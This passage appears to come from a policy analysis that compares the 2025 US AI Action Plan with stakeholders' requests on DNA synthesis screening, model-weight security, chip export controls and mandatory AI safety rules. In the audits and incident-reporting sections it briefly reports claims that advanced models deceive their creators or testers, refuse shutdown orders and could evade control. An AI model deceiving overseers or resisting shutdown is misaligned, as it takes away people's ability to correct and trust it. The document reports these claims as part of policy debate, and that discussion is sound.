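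Meanwhile, the 2024 Framework's timetable still applied. From 13 October 2026, suppliers were to look for sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they don't come from an organism on a government list. This was a sensible response to AI-designed sequences, but judging what a sequence does is much harder than comparing it with a list. The government had promised guidance before that date, but Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that there was still none on 2 October.

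### The policy of November 2026

The White House issued its replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. The policy takes effect in stages and is fully in force from October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its main terms.

Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA and RNA) with software that NIST has verified. It must also verify customers, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.

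NIST is to write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test suppliers and their software by trying to get past the screening. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also makes compliance relevant to federal payments for the purposes of the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

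This policy carries out almost all of the Plan's first action. Suppliers certified their own compliance under Biden's Framework, but a federal laboratory will now check them. NTI had asked in March 2025 for updates every two years, and the policy calls for a review at least every four.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays the reactions three specialists gave to Science. Drew Endy of Stanford thought that moving from voluntary to verified screening was real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expected the policy to make misuse harder, but found some of its wording vague and said it would give institutions' biosafety officers a lot of work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy covers only new benchtop machines. The White House encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many older ones, but does not require it. She also considered screening just one measure among many,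 and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural epidemics.

Endy worried most about funding, because NIST has a lot to do in a short time and the policy makes its duties "subject to the availability of funding". *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had already urged policymakers to fund the biosecurity work of NIST and CAISI. If NIST falls behind in verifying software, the certification at the center of the policy will also be late, or less meaningful than it should be.

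The Plan's one new idea, an exchange of information between providers, has made less progress. OSTP doesn't appear to have announced such an exchange, which the White House recommended in July 2025. Under NSTM-6, verified screeners instead report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers report concerns they can't resolve. Investigators who receive reports from many suppliers might notice a pattern, but Esvelt warned that a buyer could still divide an order among suppliers, which suggests that the problem remains.

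### Bills in Congress

Only Congress can extend the duty to screen to every supplier in the American market. On 29 January 2026, Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), which would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require DNA providers to screen their orders and customers. The bill would also set up a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools and order a review of the government's scattered powers over biosecurity, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197.

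Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined DNA companies and scientists in signing the Foundation for American Innovation's open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. Esvelt and Tom Inglesby, the director of the Johns Hopkins Center, also signed. GEN, a trade publication that printed the letter as *Open Letter*, described screening as "both pro-AI and pro-safety". AI developers had little to lose, since the law would regulate a different industry and reduce the harm that someone could do with their products.

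DNA companies want the law, which is more telling. Screening costs money, and the preamble to NSTM-6 acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip it. A universal rule would remove that disadvantage. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* makes the same case in terms of trade, arguing that companies that refused to meet American standards would lose access to the world's largest market for synthetic DNA. Foreign suppliers might then screen to keep their American customers, even without a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, also expected access to the American market to spread screening abroad, but listed gridlock in Congress and the risk that companies would capture their regulator among the obstacles.

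Neither bill had become law by mid-November. NTI wanted the sponsors to combine them into a single bill covering all providers, resellers and makers of benchtop machines, whoever the customer is. The Commerce Department would have a year to issue binding rules and would review them every two years. NIST would test screening software against AI-designed sequences. NTI hoped the bill would pass early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to introduce them again.

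## Security of AI companies and control of chips

In March 2025, several respondents asked the White House to help AI companies keep out foreign spies and to tighten controls on selling advanced chips to China. They treated these as one problem because a government that can't build or buy a frontier model may still be able to steal one, and a stolen model would give it much of what the chip controls are meant to deny it.

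### Why theft would weaken the chip controls

The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022. A thief can copy a frontier model's weights without the large number of these chips needed to train it. Anthropic argued that the thief would get the benefit of computing power that American policy had withheld, so a single theft could damage the whole system of controls. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy added that foreign governments would have more reason to steal models as the controls began to constrain them. These governments could also sabotage a model, or use an unreleased one to speed up their own research.

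A thief would still need chips to run the model. The institute cited an estimate that AI companies use 60–80% of their computing power to run models for users. A country short of chips would have to limit how widely it used a stolen model or take chips away from research. It would also have to steal again once better models came out. The argument is therefore strongest for uses that need relatively few chips, such as planning a small number of hacking operations.

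### The RAND security levels

The respondents who wanted precise security standards took them from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. All the authors worked at RAND, a research organization that advises the US government, except Dan Lahav, who runs the security company Irregular. According to Irregular's summary, the report identifies 38 ways to attack a company's weights and estimates which attackers could carry out each one, from opportunistic criminals to state operations with enormous resources.

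The report defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, for increasingly capable attackers. The Institute for Progress said a data center at SL4 can withstand routine attacks from the most capable cyber powers. It told OSTP that no AI training data center had reached this level, though one probably could within a few years. SL5 is for the same attackers making a much greater effort. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to turn SL5 into detailed requirements, says a system at that level could plausibly stop "top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions".

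### What respondents wanted for company security

Anthropic made eight requests:

- classified and unclassified channels for AI companies and intelligence agencies to exchange information about threats, including malicious use of models;
- regular cooperation between companies and intelligence agencies, including those of close allies, to monitor adversaries' capabilities;
- top priority for intelligence on adversaries' AI development;
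- faster security clearances for people in the industry;
- NIST standards for the cyber and physical security of the computing clusters that train and run models;
- NIST standards for *confidential computing*, which keeps weights and user data encrypted even while a chip is processing them;
- incentives for better security through conditions on federal purchases;
- a government study of the security that highly agentic models might need.

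Under seven of these proposals, the government would have done something for the companies or for itself. Only the purchasing conditions would have pushed a company to spend more on its own security, and a company without federal customers could have ignored them.

OpenAI's submission (Lehane, 2025) asked the government for classified intelligence on threats such as Chinese economic espionage. It also asked for faster facility clearances, which companies need for classified work and could take a year or longer to get. It proposed stricter security for American-built data centers abroad, including protection for model weights and a ban on Chinese equipment.

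The Frontier Model Forum (2025) has a program on securing frontier models, but it didn't ask for specific help with company security. Its closest requests were for research on AI security and for better information sharing among national security agencies.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wanted NIST to write standards for securing model weights at levels equivalent to SL4 and SL5, and for protecting algorithms and training data. It proposed making AI and advanced computing a critical infrastructure sector, a status that covers industries such as energy. The Department of Homeland Security would then be responsible for helping AI developers, cloud companies and chip makers with security. The institute also asked for a trial program to share information about cyberattacks with developers.

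The Institute for Progress proposed that the government set up "Special Compute Zones" for clusters of at least five gigawatts, where companies would get faster permits in return for security commitments. Companies building the most advanced clusters would have to meet existing federal security standards. Because those standards were not written for AI clusters, the government would also help design the clusters, screen staff and test security by trying to break in. The institute also proposed that the Department of Defense build and run a pilot SL4 cluster, where engineers could learn how much such security reduces performance.

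The institute also wanted research on chip security. Nvidia's newest products already offered confidential computing within a server rack, but it wasn't robust enough to protect an entire cluster. An attacker with physical access could also learn secrets from a chip's electromagnetic emissions. The institute proposed a prize for tamper-resistant enclosures that don't slow the chips down much.

### What companies got from the Plan

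Under the heading "Protect Commercial and Government AI Innovations", the Plan recommends one action. The Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, CAISI and intelligence agencies are to "collaborate with leading American AI developers" so that companies can protect their innovations from hackers, insiders and other threats. The action is broad enough to cover almost anything on Anthropic's list, but an agency could also fulfill it by holding a few meetings. It doesn't mention model weights or set a security level for companies to reach.

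The White House was far more demanding about the government's own data centers. It wrote that those running AI for the military and intelligence agencies must resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which is close to the definition of SL5. The Plan recommends working with industry to write new technical standards for these data centers. Companies could adopt the standards for commercial data centers, but the Plan would not require them to. A frontier model might therefore be very well protected on a military server while a copy of the same weights sat in its developer's less secure data center.

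The Plan also recommends an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security. Companies in other industries use similar centers to pool warnings about attacks, and Anthropic had named those centers as a model for its proposed channels. But the White House described the new center as serving critical infrastructure sectors, and it didn't adopt the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's suggestion to make AI a sector of its own. The center might therefore do more to warn companies in existing sectors, such as power companies, about attacks on their AI tools than to warn AI developers about spies.

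The White House adopted the faster data center permits without most of the security commitments. The Plan calls for "security guardrails", but these are meant to keep adversaries' equipment out of American AI infrastructure and would not require developers to protect their model weights from theft. This is a significant loss for the Institute for Progress, because the government has less to bargain with once companies can get fast permits without those commitments.

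| Request | Nearest match in the Plan | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: channels for threat information | AI-ISAC for critical infrastructure | Adopted for a different purpose |
| Anthropic: cooperation to monitor adversaries | Cooperation to protect American AI | Adopted for a different purpose |
| Anthropic: priority for intelligence on adversaries' AI | Priority for intelligence on foreign frontier projects | Adopted in substance |
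| Anthropic and OpenAI: faster clearances | None | Absent |
| Anthropic: standards for training and inference clusters | Standards for military and intelligence data centers | Adopted for a different purpose |
| Anthropic: standards for confidential computing | None | Absent |
| Anthropic: security incentives through federal purchasing | None | Absent |
| Anthropic: study of security for highly agentic models | None | Absent |
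| OpenAI: classified threat intelligence for companies | General cooperation with developers on security | Adopted with weaker force |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy: SL4 and SL5 standards for model weights | Standards for military and intelligence data centers | Adopted for a different purpose |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy: AI as a critical infrastructure sector | None | Absent |
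| Institute for Progress: security commitments in return for permits | Faster permits, with limits on adversaries' equipment | Adopted with weaker force |
| Institute for Progress: a pilot SL4 cluster | Standards and wider use of classified computing | Adopted with weaker force |

Some security organizations were more positive about this part of the Plan than the grades suggest. The Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, supported what it called the Plan's emphasis on preventing model theft. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy looked forward to a government "nervous system" for AI threats and praised the attention to secure defense systems, though that leaves open whether the AI developers themselves would be secure.

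### Security standards after the Plan

IST had warned that most frontier developers were unprepared to defend themselves, and it set up a task force on SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, argued that AI data centers need rules that suit their particular work, that engineers can update, and that slow researchers down as little as possible. The advice is voluntary, and companies can follow it without waiting for a federal standard.

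RAND extended its framework in July 2026 because a company can lose its lead without losing any model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal the techniques and know-how that make models better, and proposes a separate set of five security levels for protecting them. An employee can give away some of these ideas in a short conversation, so encrypting files won't protect them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy was right to ask for protection beyond weights, although protecting ideas may also mean limiting what researchers can tell each other.

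Nor can the government use Trump's voluntary pact of September 2026 to compel companies to spend more on security.

### Chip requests and the Diffusion Rule

Several of the chip proposals concerned the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration dropped before it published the Plan. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. It created a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips and for the weights of the most advanced closed models, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Eighteen allies could receive chips freely, most other countries faced limits on quantity, and China and other countries under US arms embargoes faced the strictest controls.

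The rule let most foreign buyers outside that last group import up to about 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips a year without a license. Anthropic estimated that such an order would cost about $40 million and wanted a lower threshold to make smuggling harder. The Institute for Progress calculated that a smuggler could use 60 shell companies to import 100,000 H100s, as many as the largest data centers under construction would hold. It proposed a much lower limit for countries with a smuggling problem, with exceptions for chips whose location can be verified.

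Anthropic also wanted countries at high risk of chip smuggling to sign an agreement with the United States before hosting data centers with more than 50,000 American chips. The agreement would require them to align their export controls with American ones, act against smuggling, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military. OpenAI took a more commercial approach. It proposed keeping the rule's three tiers of countries but moving more countries into the top one.

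The two institutes joined Anthropic in asking for controls on the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for China. According to the Institute for Progress, it is worse than the H100 for training a model from scratch but about 20% faster at running a finished one. Speed at running models had become more important because newer "reasoning" models use a lot of computing power to answer a question, and developers use the output of existing models to train the next ones. The institute suggested controlling chips that can read their memory faster than two terabytes per second. The H20 can read four terabytes per second, while the best Chinese chip could read 1.6. OpenAI also suggested controls on chips for running models at large scale, but didn't name the H20.

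Both Anthropic and the Institute for Progress wanted more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The institute pointed out that one shipment of smuggled chips had been worth almost twice the bureau's enforcement budget. BIS had asked for an extra $32 million.

In May 2025, shortly before companies would have had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It kept older controls on sales to China and most of the Middle East, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains. The decision made the requests to adjust the rule's tiers and thresholds obsolete two months before the Plan. It also moved policy away from what Anthropic wanted, because a buyer in a country such as Malaysia would face no new license requirement. BIS also dropped the planned control on exporting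 model weights.

### Chips in the Plan

In the Plan, the White House called access to advanced computing a matter of "geostrategic competition and national security" and promised creative enforcement. It told the Commerce Department, OSTP and the National Security Council to "explore" using *location verification* to check that chips aren't in countries of concern. In one method, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wanted the government to study, a trusted server sends the chip a coded request and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance.

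The Commerce Department was also to work with intelligence officials to find out where smugglers were diverting chips and check more often on buyers in high-risk countries. The White House recommended new controls on the subsystems of chipmaking machines, since existing controls covered the major machines but left out many of their parts. It wanted allies to adopt similar controls and suggested using tariffs against allies that instead supplied adversaries.

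| Request | Nearest match in the Plan | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and both institutes: control the H20 | None | Absent |
| Anthropic: agreements with countries that host large data centers | Diplomacy to align allies' export controls | Adopted with weaker force |
| Anthropic and Institute for Progress: lower license-free threshold | None | Absent |
| Anthropic and Institute for Progress: more money for BIS | More monitoring, but no money | Absent |
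| Anthropic: export controls on certain model weights | None | Absent |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy: study location verification | Explore its use | Adopted in substance |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy: intelligence on smuggling networks for BIS | Joint enforcement effort with intelligence officials | Adopted in substance |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy: pilot registry of chips | None | Absent |
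| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy: reports from cloud companies on Chinese customers | None | Absent |
| OpenAI: keep the Diffusion Rule's tiers, with changes | None | Absent |
| OpenAI: controls on components for making advanced chips | Controls on manufacturing subsystems | Adopted in substance |

Most of the requests the Plan adopted were for enforcing export controls or closing gaps in the controls on chip manufacturing. These would cost Nvidia few lawful sales, far fewer than a ban on the H20 would. This fits an administration that wanted to stop smuggling but had not decided how much to let companies sell to China.

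### From the H20 to the H200

The administration briefly did what Anthropic wanted on the H20 when it began requiring a license for sales to China in April 2025. In July, the month the Plan came out, it reversed course and let Nvidia prepare to resume sales. The Plan doesn't mention the H20, so the grade of "absent" is correct for the text. But it understates the disagreement on policy, since officials were doing the opposite of what Anthropic and the two institutes had recommended.

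In December 2025, Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a considerably stronger chip. Evertiq's *Trump approves limited Nvidia H200 AI chip exports to China* (2025) reported that the government would take a 25% cut, up from the 15% officials had discussed in August. The newer Blackwell and Rubin chips stayed off limits. In January 2026, BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Sales to China could not exceed half of Nvidia's sales to American customers, and an outside US laboratory had to test the chips before export, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

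The argument for selling chips to China was that a complete ban would help Chinese chipmakers. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials concluded limited sales could slow China's push for chip independence while it remained cut off from the best chips. The Institute for Progress had acknowledged part of this argument in March, when it warned that broad bans create demand for foreign alternatives, but it still wanted to control the H20.

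By May 2026, the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, but Nvidia hadn't delivered any because the buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing (Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026)). Chinese officials wanted companies to use domestic chips. They also reportedly worried about hidden vulnerabilities in chips that had to pass through the United States, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Location verification could add to that worry, even if it couldn't switch the chips off.

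Nvidia eventually sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. In November, about 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. That is six times the number of chips in the Institute for Progress's smuggling example, and an H200 has about the same maximum computing power as an H100. If Beijing had admitted them all, far more chips would have reached China through lawful sales than through the loophole that the institute wanted to close.

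On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Sales had stopped, at least for the time being, although the administration had not withdrawn its approval.

### The remote access rule of November 2026

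Chinese companies could also get computing power by renting time on American chips in other countries, and data centers in Southeast Asia grew partly to serve them. On 16 November 2026, BIS released a rule to limit these rentals. The rule was due to take effect on publication three days later. It also formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, a year and a half after BIS decided not to enforce it.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a license if they know a data center anywhere will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other restricted countries. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centers count together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's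 work among several sites. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report monthly (Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). For other buyers in those five countries, the rule is stricter than the lower threshold Anthropic had requested. The Institute for Progress had named Malaysia and Singapore as places where officials suspected large-scale smuggling.

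Data centers will have to find out who owns their customers, and a supplier must treat a refusal to share that information as a warning. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had proposed similar customer checks for cloud companies, but the Plan left them out. The new requirement is binding on companies, but it concerns who uses the chips, so an operator could comply fully and still protect the model weights on its servers poorly.

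The rule may be open to legal challenge. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls, and it had supported a bill to expand its authority over remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). But BIS now says that a 2023 restriction already covered providing computing capacity to Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A data center operator that relied on the earlier advice would have good reason to contest that reading. BIS also, unusually, announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale took this as a sign of disagreement within the government.

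## Proposals the Plan left out or opposed

The Plan would impose almost no duties on companies that develop AI models. Several respondents had asked for such duties in March 2025, including compulsory audits, reports of dangerous incidents, and protection for whistleblowers. The export rule of November 2026 imposed duties on companies that sell AI chips or rent out computing power.

The omissions partly reflect the Plan's focus on what the federal government could do soon. AGORA's editors describe the Plan as applying mainly to government rather than the private sector, and its introduction says its goals are for "near-term execution by the Federal government". Requiring every frontier developer to submit to testing would probably take an act of Congress. But officials could have recommended a bill, and some of the proposals didn't need legislation.

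### Compulsory tests and outside audits

The Center for AI Policy's *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) urged the administration to introduce "third-party national security audits for advanced AI" and called them its "number one priority". The group's press release the next day, *CAIP Calls for Mandatory National Security Audits* (2025), said the audits would be compulsory and would help security agencies understand the threats and verify that leading American systems were secure.

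The group included a much broader concern under the label of national security. It wrote in the same summary that advanced models already deceive their creators and refuse orders to shut down, and that a total loss of control could kill millions of people. It also wanted the government to insist that frontier developers take part in emergency planning.

The Future of Life Institute proposed another binding rule, an automatic off-switch that would halt a system when it behaves dangerously and that only a person could reverse. The most capable systems would also have a dead-man's switch, and developers would have to test all these mechanisms regularly. Brakel, the institute's policy director, also wanted mandatory tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. He said almost all respondents agreed that NIST could oversee AI, which is hard to reconcile with IFP's finding that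 most individual respondents wrote about copyright.

At least one private citizen made a similar request. Davis (2025) asked for mandatory reporting of frontier training runs, which he thought would give the government "critical visibility without unduly burdening innovation". Biden's executive order required similar reporting until Trump revoked it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted weapons safeguards in federal contracts and suggested a test officials could use, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety had developed. It also wanted intelligence agencies to offer AI companies regular *penetration tests*, in which friendly experts try to break into their systems. The tests would be voluntary except for companies that wanted defense contracts or leased federal land for their data centers.

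In place of all this, the Plan has voluntary testing by CAISI and suggests that regulators explore using evaluations under existing law. The White House did use federal contracts to require that developers' language models be free of ideological bias, so it evidently had no objection in principle to setting terms for AI companies that wanted government business.

### Public reports on safety

On the day the Plan came out, Anthropic wrote that leading developers should have to report publicly on their safety tests and their models' capabilities. It wanted standards that outsiders could verify, focused on catastrophic risks, and "would have liked to see the report do more on this topic". Public reporting was not among the main requests in Anthropic's March submission, so the White House had not clearly rejected a request from the company.

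Anthropic argued that such a rule would not slow innovation. It pointed out that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic already had voluntary safety frameworks, and that it had released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections against misuse for weapons. This is decent evidence that a company can take these precautions and still compete. An opponent could reply that a rule is unnecessary if the leading companies already do what it requires. The best answer is probably that a company can abandon a voluntary framework when competition gets harder, and that a new competitor may never adopt one.

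Under the Plan, an American developer could keep all its safety results private. The Plan's few disclosure measures apply to CAISI, which is to publish evaluations of Chinese models as appropriate, and to federally funded scientists, who must disclose certain datasets that AI models use in their research.

### Reporting incidents

Respondents disagreed on whether companies should have to report incidents. The Future of Life Institute wanted a legal duty to report, with NIST specifying which security incidents companies must always report. Americans for Responsible Innovation asked only for a voluntary, confidential channel for companies to tell policymakers about dangerous AI behavior. The Center for AI Policy wanted frontier AI recognized as essential infrastructure, which it expected would help the government gather data on cyber incidents.

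Under the heading "Promote Mature Federal Capacity for AI Incident Response", the White House recommended that NIST work with industry on standards and equipment for response teams. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend federal networks, is to revise its playbooks for responding to cyber incidents to require agencies' security chiefs to consult their chief AI officers and CAISI. Defense, homeland security and intelligence officials are to "encourage" people to share information about AI vulnerabilities.

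None of these measures requires companies to report incidents. They also rest on a narrower idea of an incident, because the White House was planning for AI failures that disrupt critical services or infrastructure. That would not include a model that tries to deceive its testers in a laboratory. Americans for Responsible Innovation hoped to collect reports of such behavior because they would give officials concrete evidence before anyone got hurt.

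### Whistleblowers and liability

The Plan doesn't mention whistleblowers. Americans for Responsible Innovation had wanted to protect employees who report dangerous activities through proper channels, even if those activities are "not clearly illegal". This matters because an AI company can take a large risk without breaking any law. The group modeled its proposal on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's program for handling safety allegations from nuclear workers. The Future of Life Institute wanted the White House to work with Congress on a whistleblower program.

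Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, two months before the Plan, with support from both parties. According to Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try*, he and Democratic Senator Chris Coons later introduced nearly identical protections. AIWI, a group that works to protect AI whistleblowers, welcomed Grassley's bill but wanted courts to be able to intervene before an employee had won a case. It also wanted to protect people who go public because the official channels have failed or the danger is imminent.

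Liability, a company's legal responsibility for harm, received less attention in the submissions compared here. The Future of Life Institute came closest when it asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, to investigate AI with superhuman powers of persuasion. It also wanted Congress to let the FTC fine companies that develop or deploy such systems.

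The White House instead recommended reviewing every FTC investigation begun under Biden to make sure that none would "advance theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". Officials would also review the commission's final orders and settlements, and try to change or cancel those that burdened AI too much. The FTC could still open new cases, but its lawyers would have good reason to hesitate before testing a new legal theory against an AI company.

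| Request | Nearest match in the Plan | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy: compulsory outside audits | None | Absent |
| Center for AI Policy: developers take part in emergency planning | Work with industry on incident response | Adopted with weaker force |
| Future of Life Institute: compulsory off-switches | None | Absent |
| Future of Life Institute: duty to report security incidents | Encouragement to share information on vulnerabilities | Adopted with weaker force |
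| Americans for Responsible Innovation: voluntary channel for reporting dangerous AI behavior | Encouragement to share information on vulnerabilities | Adopted for a different purpose |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation: whistleblower protection | None | Absent |
| Future of Life Institute: FTC action against manipulative AI | Review of FTC cases and orders that burden AI | Contradicted |
| Future of Life Institute: export controls that cover open models | Support for open models | Contradicted |

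### The Plan's words for risk

Most of the dangers named in the Plan come from people who misuse, steal or attack AI systems. The White House lists cyberattacks, weapons, deepfakes, data poisoning and foreign backdoors. The terms "catastrophe", "catastrophic", "existential" and "loss of control" do not appear. "Safety" appears once, in "safety-critical". Safety researchers use "alignment" to mean making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, but the Plan uses the word when discussing Chinese Communist Party talking points, workforce investments and the policies of allies.

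A word search can miss a danger that is described without its usual name. The Plan says in its passage on interpretability that frontier systems are hard to predict, and its promise to monitor "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI" is broad enough to include a system that escapes human control. But the White House did not assign that monitoring to any agency, except where CAISI tests for national security risks. The Plan therefore offers some support for studying loss of control but does not require officials to do so.

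The White House also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, had asked NIST in *CDT Comments on AI Action Plan* (2025) to keep building on the framework. The group wanted standards to cover present harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, as well as the risk of weapons.

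### Open-weight models

Anyone can download, run and modify an *open-weight* model. Users can also remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the copies back. Several safety groups therefore wanted limits on releasing the most capable models with open weights.

The White House wanted more open models. It argued that startups could build on them without depending on one supplier, and that businesses and governments could use them with sensitive data they can't send to another company. It also saw strategic value in open models because they might become global standards, and said America should have leading ones "founded on American values". The Commerce Department is to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models.

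The Future of Life Institute cited the same rivalry with China to argue for restrictions. It wanted NIST to identify the few models that should fall under export controls, based on intelligence assessments and how useful the models are for cyberattacks and weapons. Models with published weights would not be exempt, because terms of service that forbid dangerous uses are unlikely to stop a foreign agent. The institute also proposed that large clusters of chips running these models stop working unless they regularly receive a signal from an authorized server.

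Other respondents supported open models. The Institute for Progress included them among its six priorities, and the Center for Democracy & Technology wanted the Plan to promote "an open AI ecosystem". On this issue, the White House agreed with some groups that had also asked for better testing or standards.

The two positions conflict only over a small number of models. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that most models are not dangerous, and the White House's arguments about startups and sensitive data would still apply if the government restricted only a handful. Keeping an American model closed does little good if a Chinese company releases an equally capable one, though it does delay the spread of its capabilities if the American model is well ahead. The Plan lets developers decide whether to keep a model closed, even if CAISI has found it dangerous.

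### Money for states with AI laws

The White House wrote in the Plan that neither Washington nor the states should "smother" such an important technology with bureaucracy while it is still young. It quoted Vice President JD Vance's warning that onerous regulation would unfairly benefit established companies and paralyze a promising technology. The Plan says that federal money for AI should not go to states whose "burdensome" rules would waste it, but that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws.

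The Office of Management and Budget is to make sure that agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award discretionary funds, and that they limit the money if those rules might make it less effective. The Federal Communications Commission is to examine whether state AI laws interfere with its own work. OpenAI and Google had asked for a stronger measure, federal law that would override state laws. But the Plan does not define "burdensome" or "prudent", and a state legislature that can't tell which word applies to its bill may decide not to risk losing the money.

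Anthropic shared the worry about a patchwork of laws and said it would prefer a single national transparency standard, but it called a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws "too blunt an instrument". It continued to oppose blocking states from protecting their citizens against powerful AI "if the federal government fails to act". The White House had offered no national safety standard to replace the state laws it wanted to discourage.

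### State laws after the Plan

California had been working on similar proposals before the Plan came out. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and set up a group of experts to advise on a better approach. The group published its draft report in March 2025, a few days after comments on the Plan were due. Encode (2025), a youth-led advocacy group, welcomed the draft's recommendations for outside audits and whistleblower protection and described them as key provisions of the vetoed bill.

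Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, in September 2025. The law requires the largest frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Tech Policy Press' *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers*, written while SB 53 was a bill, explains that the bill would also make large developers set up an anonymous channel for employees' concerns. Each violation of the law can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, but the law doesn't require outside audits.

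New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish safety plans. Once the law takes effect in January 2027, they will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. A 2025 Illinois bill, HB 3506, would bar large developers from using contracts or policies to keep employees from reporting critical risks, and would let employees seek damages for retaliation.

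These states gave the public much of what Anthropic had found missing from the Plan. A developer can't easily publish a safety framework only to Californians, so readers everywhere can use it.

In December 2025, Trump increased the pressure on states by signing an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of them. The White House published its recommendations to Congress in March 2026, and the Future of Life Institute's head of US policy issued a statement in response. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so companies still had to obey California's unless a court or Congress intervened.

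### The White House accord of September 2026

In 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears of faster and easier cyberattacks, Americans for Responsible Innovation began asking for more than it had in its submission. In May, its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) argued that frontier models were becoming too important to national security "to rely on developer discretion alone". The letter took the companies' testing agreements with CAISI as a sign that they were coming to the same view, although a company may sign a voluntary agreement to avoid a compulsory one.

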